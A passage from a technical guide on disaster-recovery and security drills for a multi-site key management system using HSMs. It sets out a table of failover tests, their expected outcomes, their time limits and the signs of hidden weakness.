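A drill should test security as well as speed. For example, while one HSM is switched off, a tester can use an unapproved program to request a data key. If the request succeeds, the failover has bypassed a check. Drills can also create risks, since restoring the master key to a spare HSM makes another copy. Two people should watch staff erase that copy afterwards.

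If the recovery instructions are on a server that can't start without the KMS, nobody can read them when the KMS is down. The company should keep printed copies with the backup cards. It should also test the instructions by asking someone who did not write them to follow them.

The table assumes that each of the three sites has an HSM holding the same master key, a KMS with a five-minute lease, and its own copy of the checkpoint. The time limits are suggestions based on the earlier estimates.

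| Drill | Expected behaviour | Time limit | Sign of a hidden weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost HSM: switch off site A's HSM | A's servers get the data key from site B after the usual checks | 1 minute to switch, 1 day to put an approved spare into service | No alarm sounds, or the spare joins without two people's approval |
| Lost site: treat A and everything in it as destroyed | B and C keep serving customers and changing policy, and custodians restore the master key to a spare HSM elsewhere | 1 minute for a new leader, 1 day for the restore | Someone needs a password, card or document that was at A |
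| Network split: cut C's links to A and B | C stops releasing keys while its running groups carry on, and it adopts the majority's policy when the links return | 5 minutes | C releases a key in the sixth minute, or its old policy replaces the new one |
| Revoked image: withdraw a harmless test version of the loading program and try to start it everywhere | Every site refuses it the data key | 1 minute with working links, 5 minutes without | One site accepts it, or accepts it again after staff restore its KMS from a backup |
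| Lost custodian: exclude one of the five without warning | Three of the other four restore the key, and the company issues new shares and destroys the old ones | 1 day for the restore, 1 week for the new shares | A second card or PIN fails, or old cards can still open the current backup |
| Corrupted checkpoint: alter one chunk of B's copy and load it on a spare server group | The server rejects the chunk, raises an alarm and fetches a good one from another site | Less than 1 second more than the usual 400 seconds | The model loads without an alarm, or the other site's chunk has the same damage |
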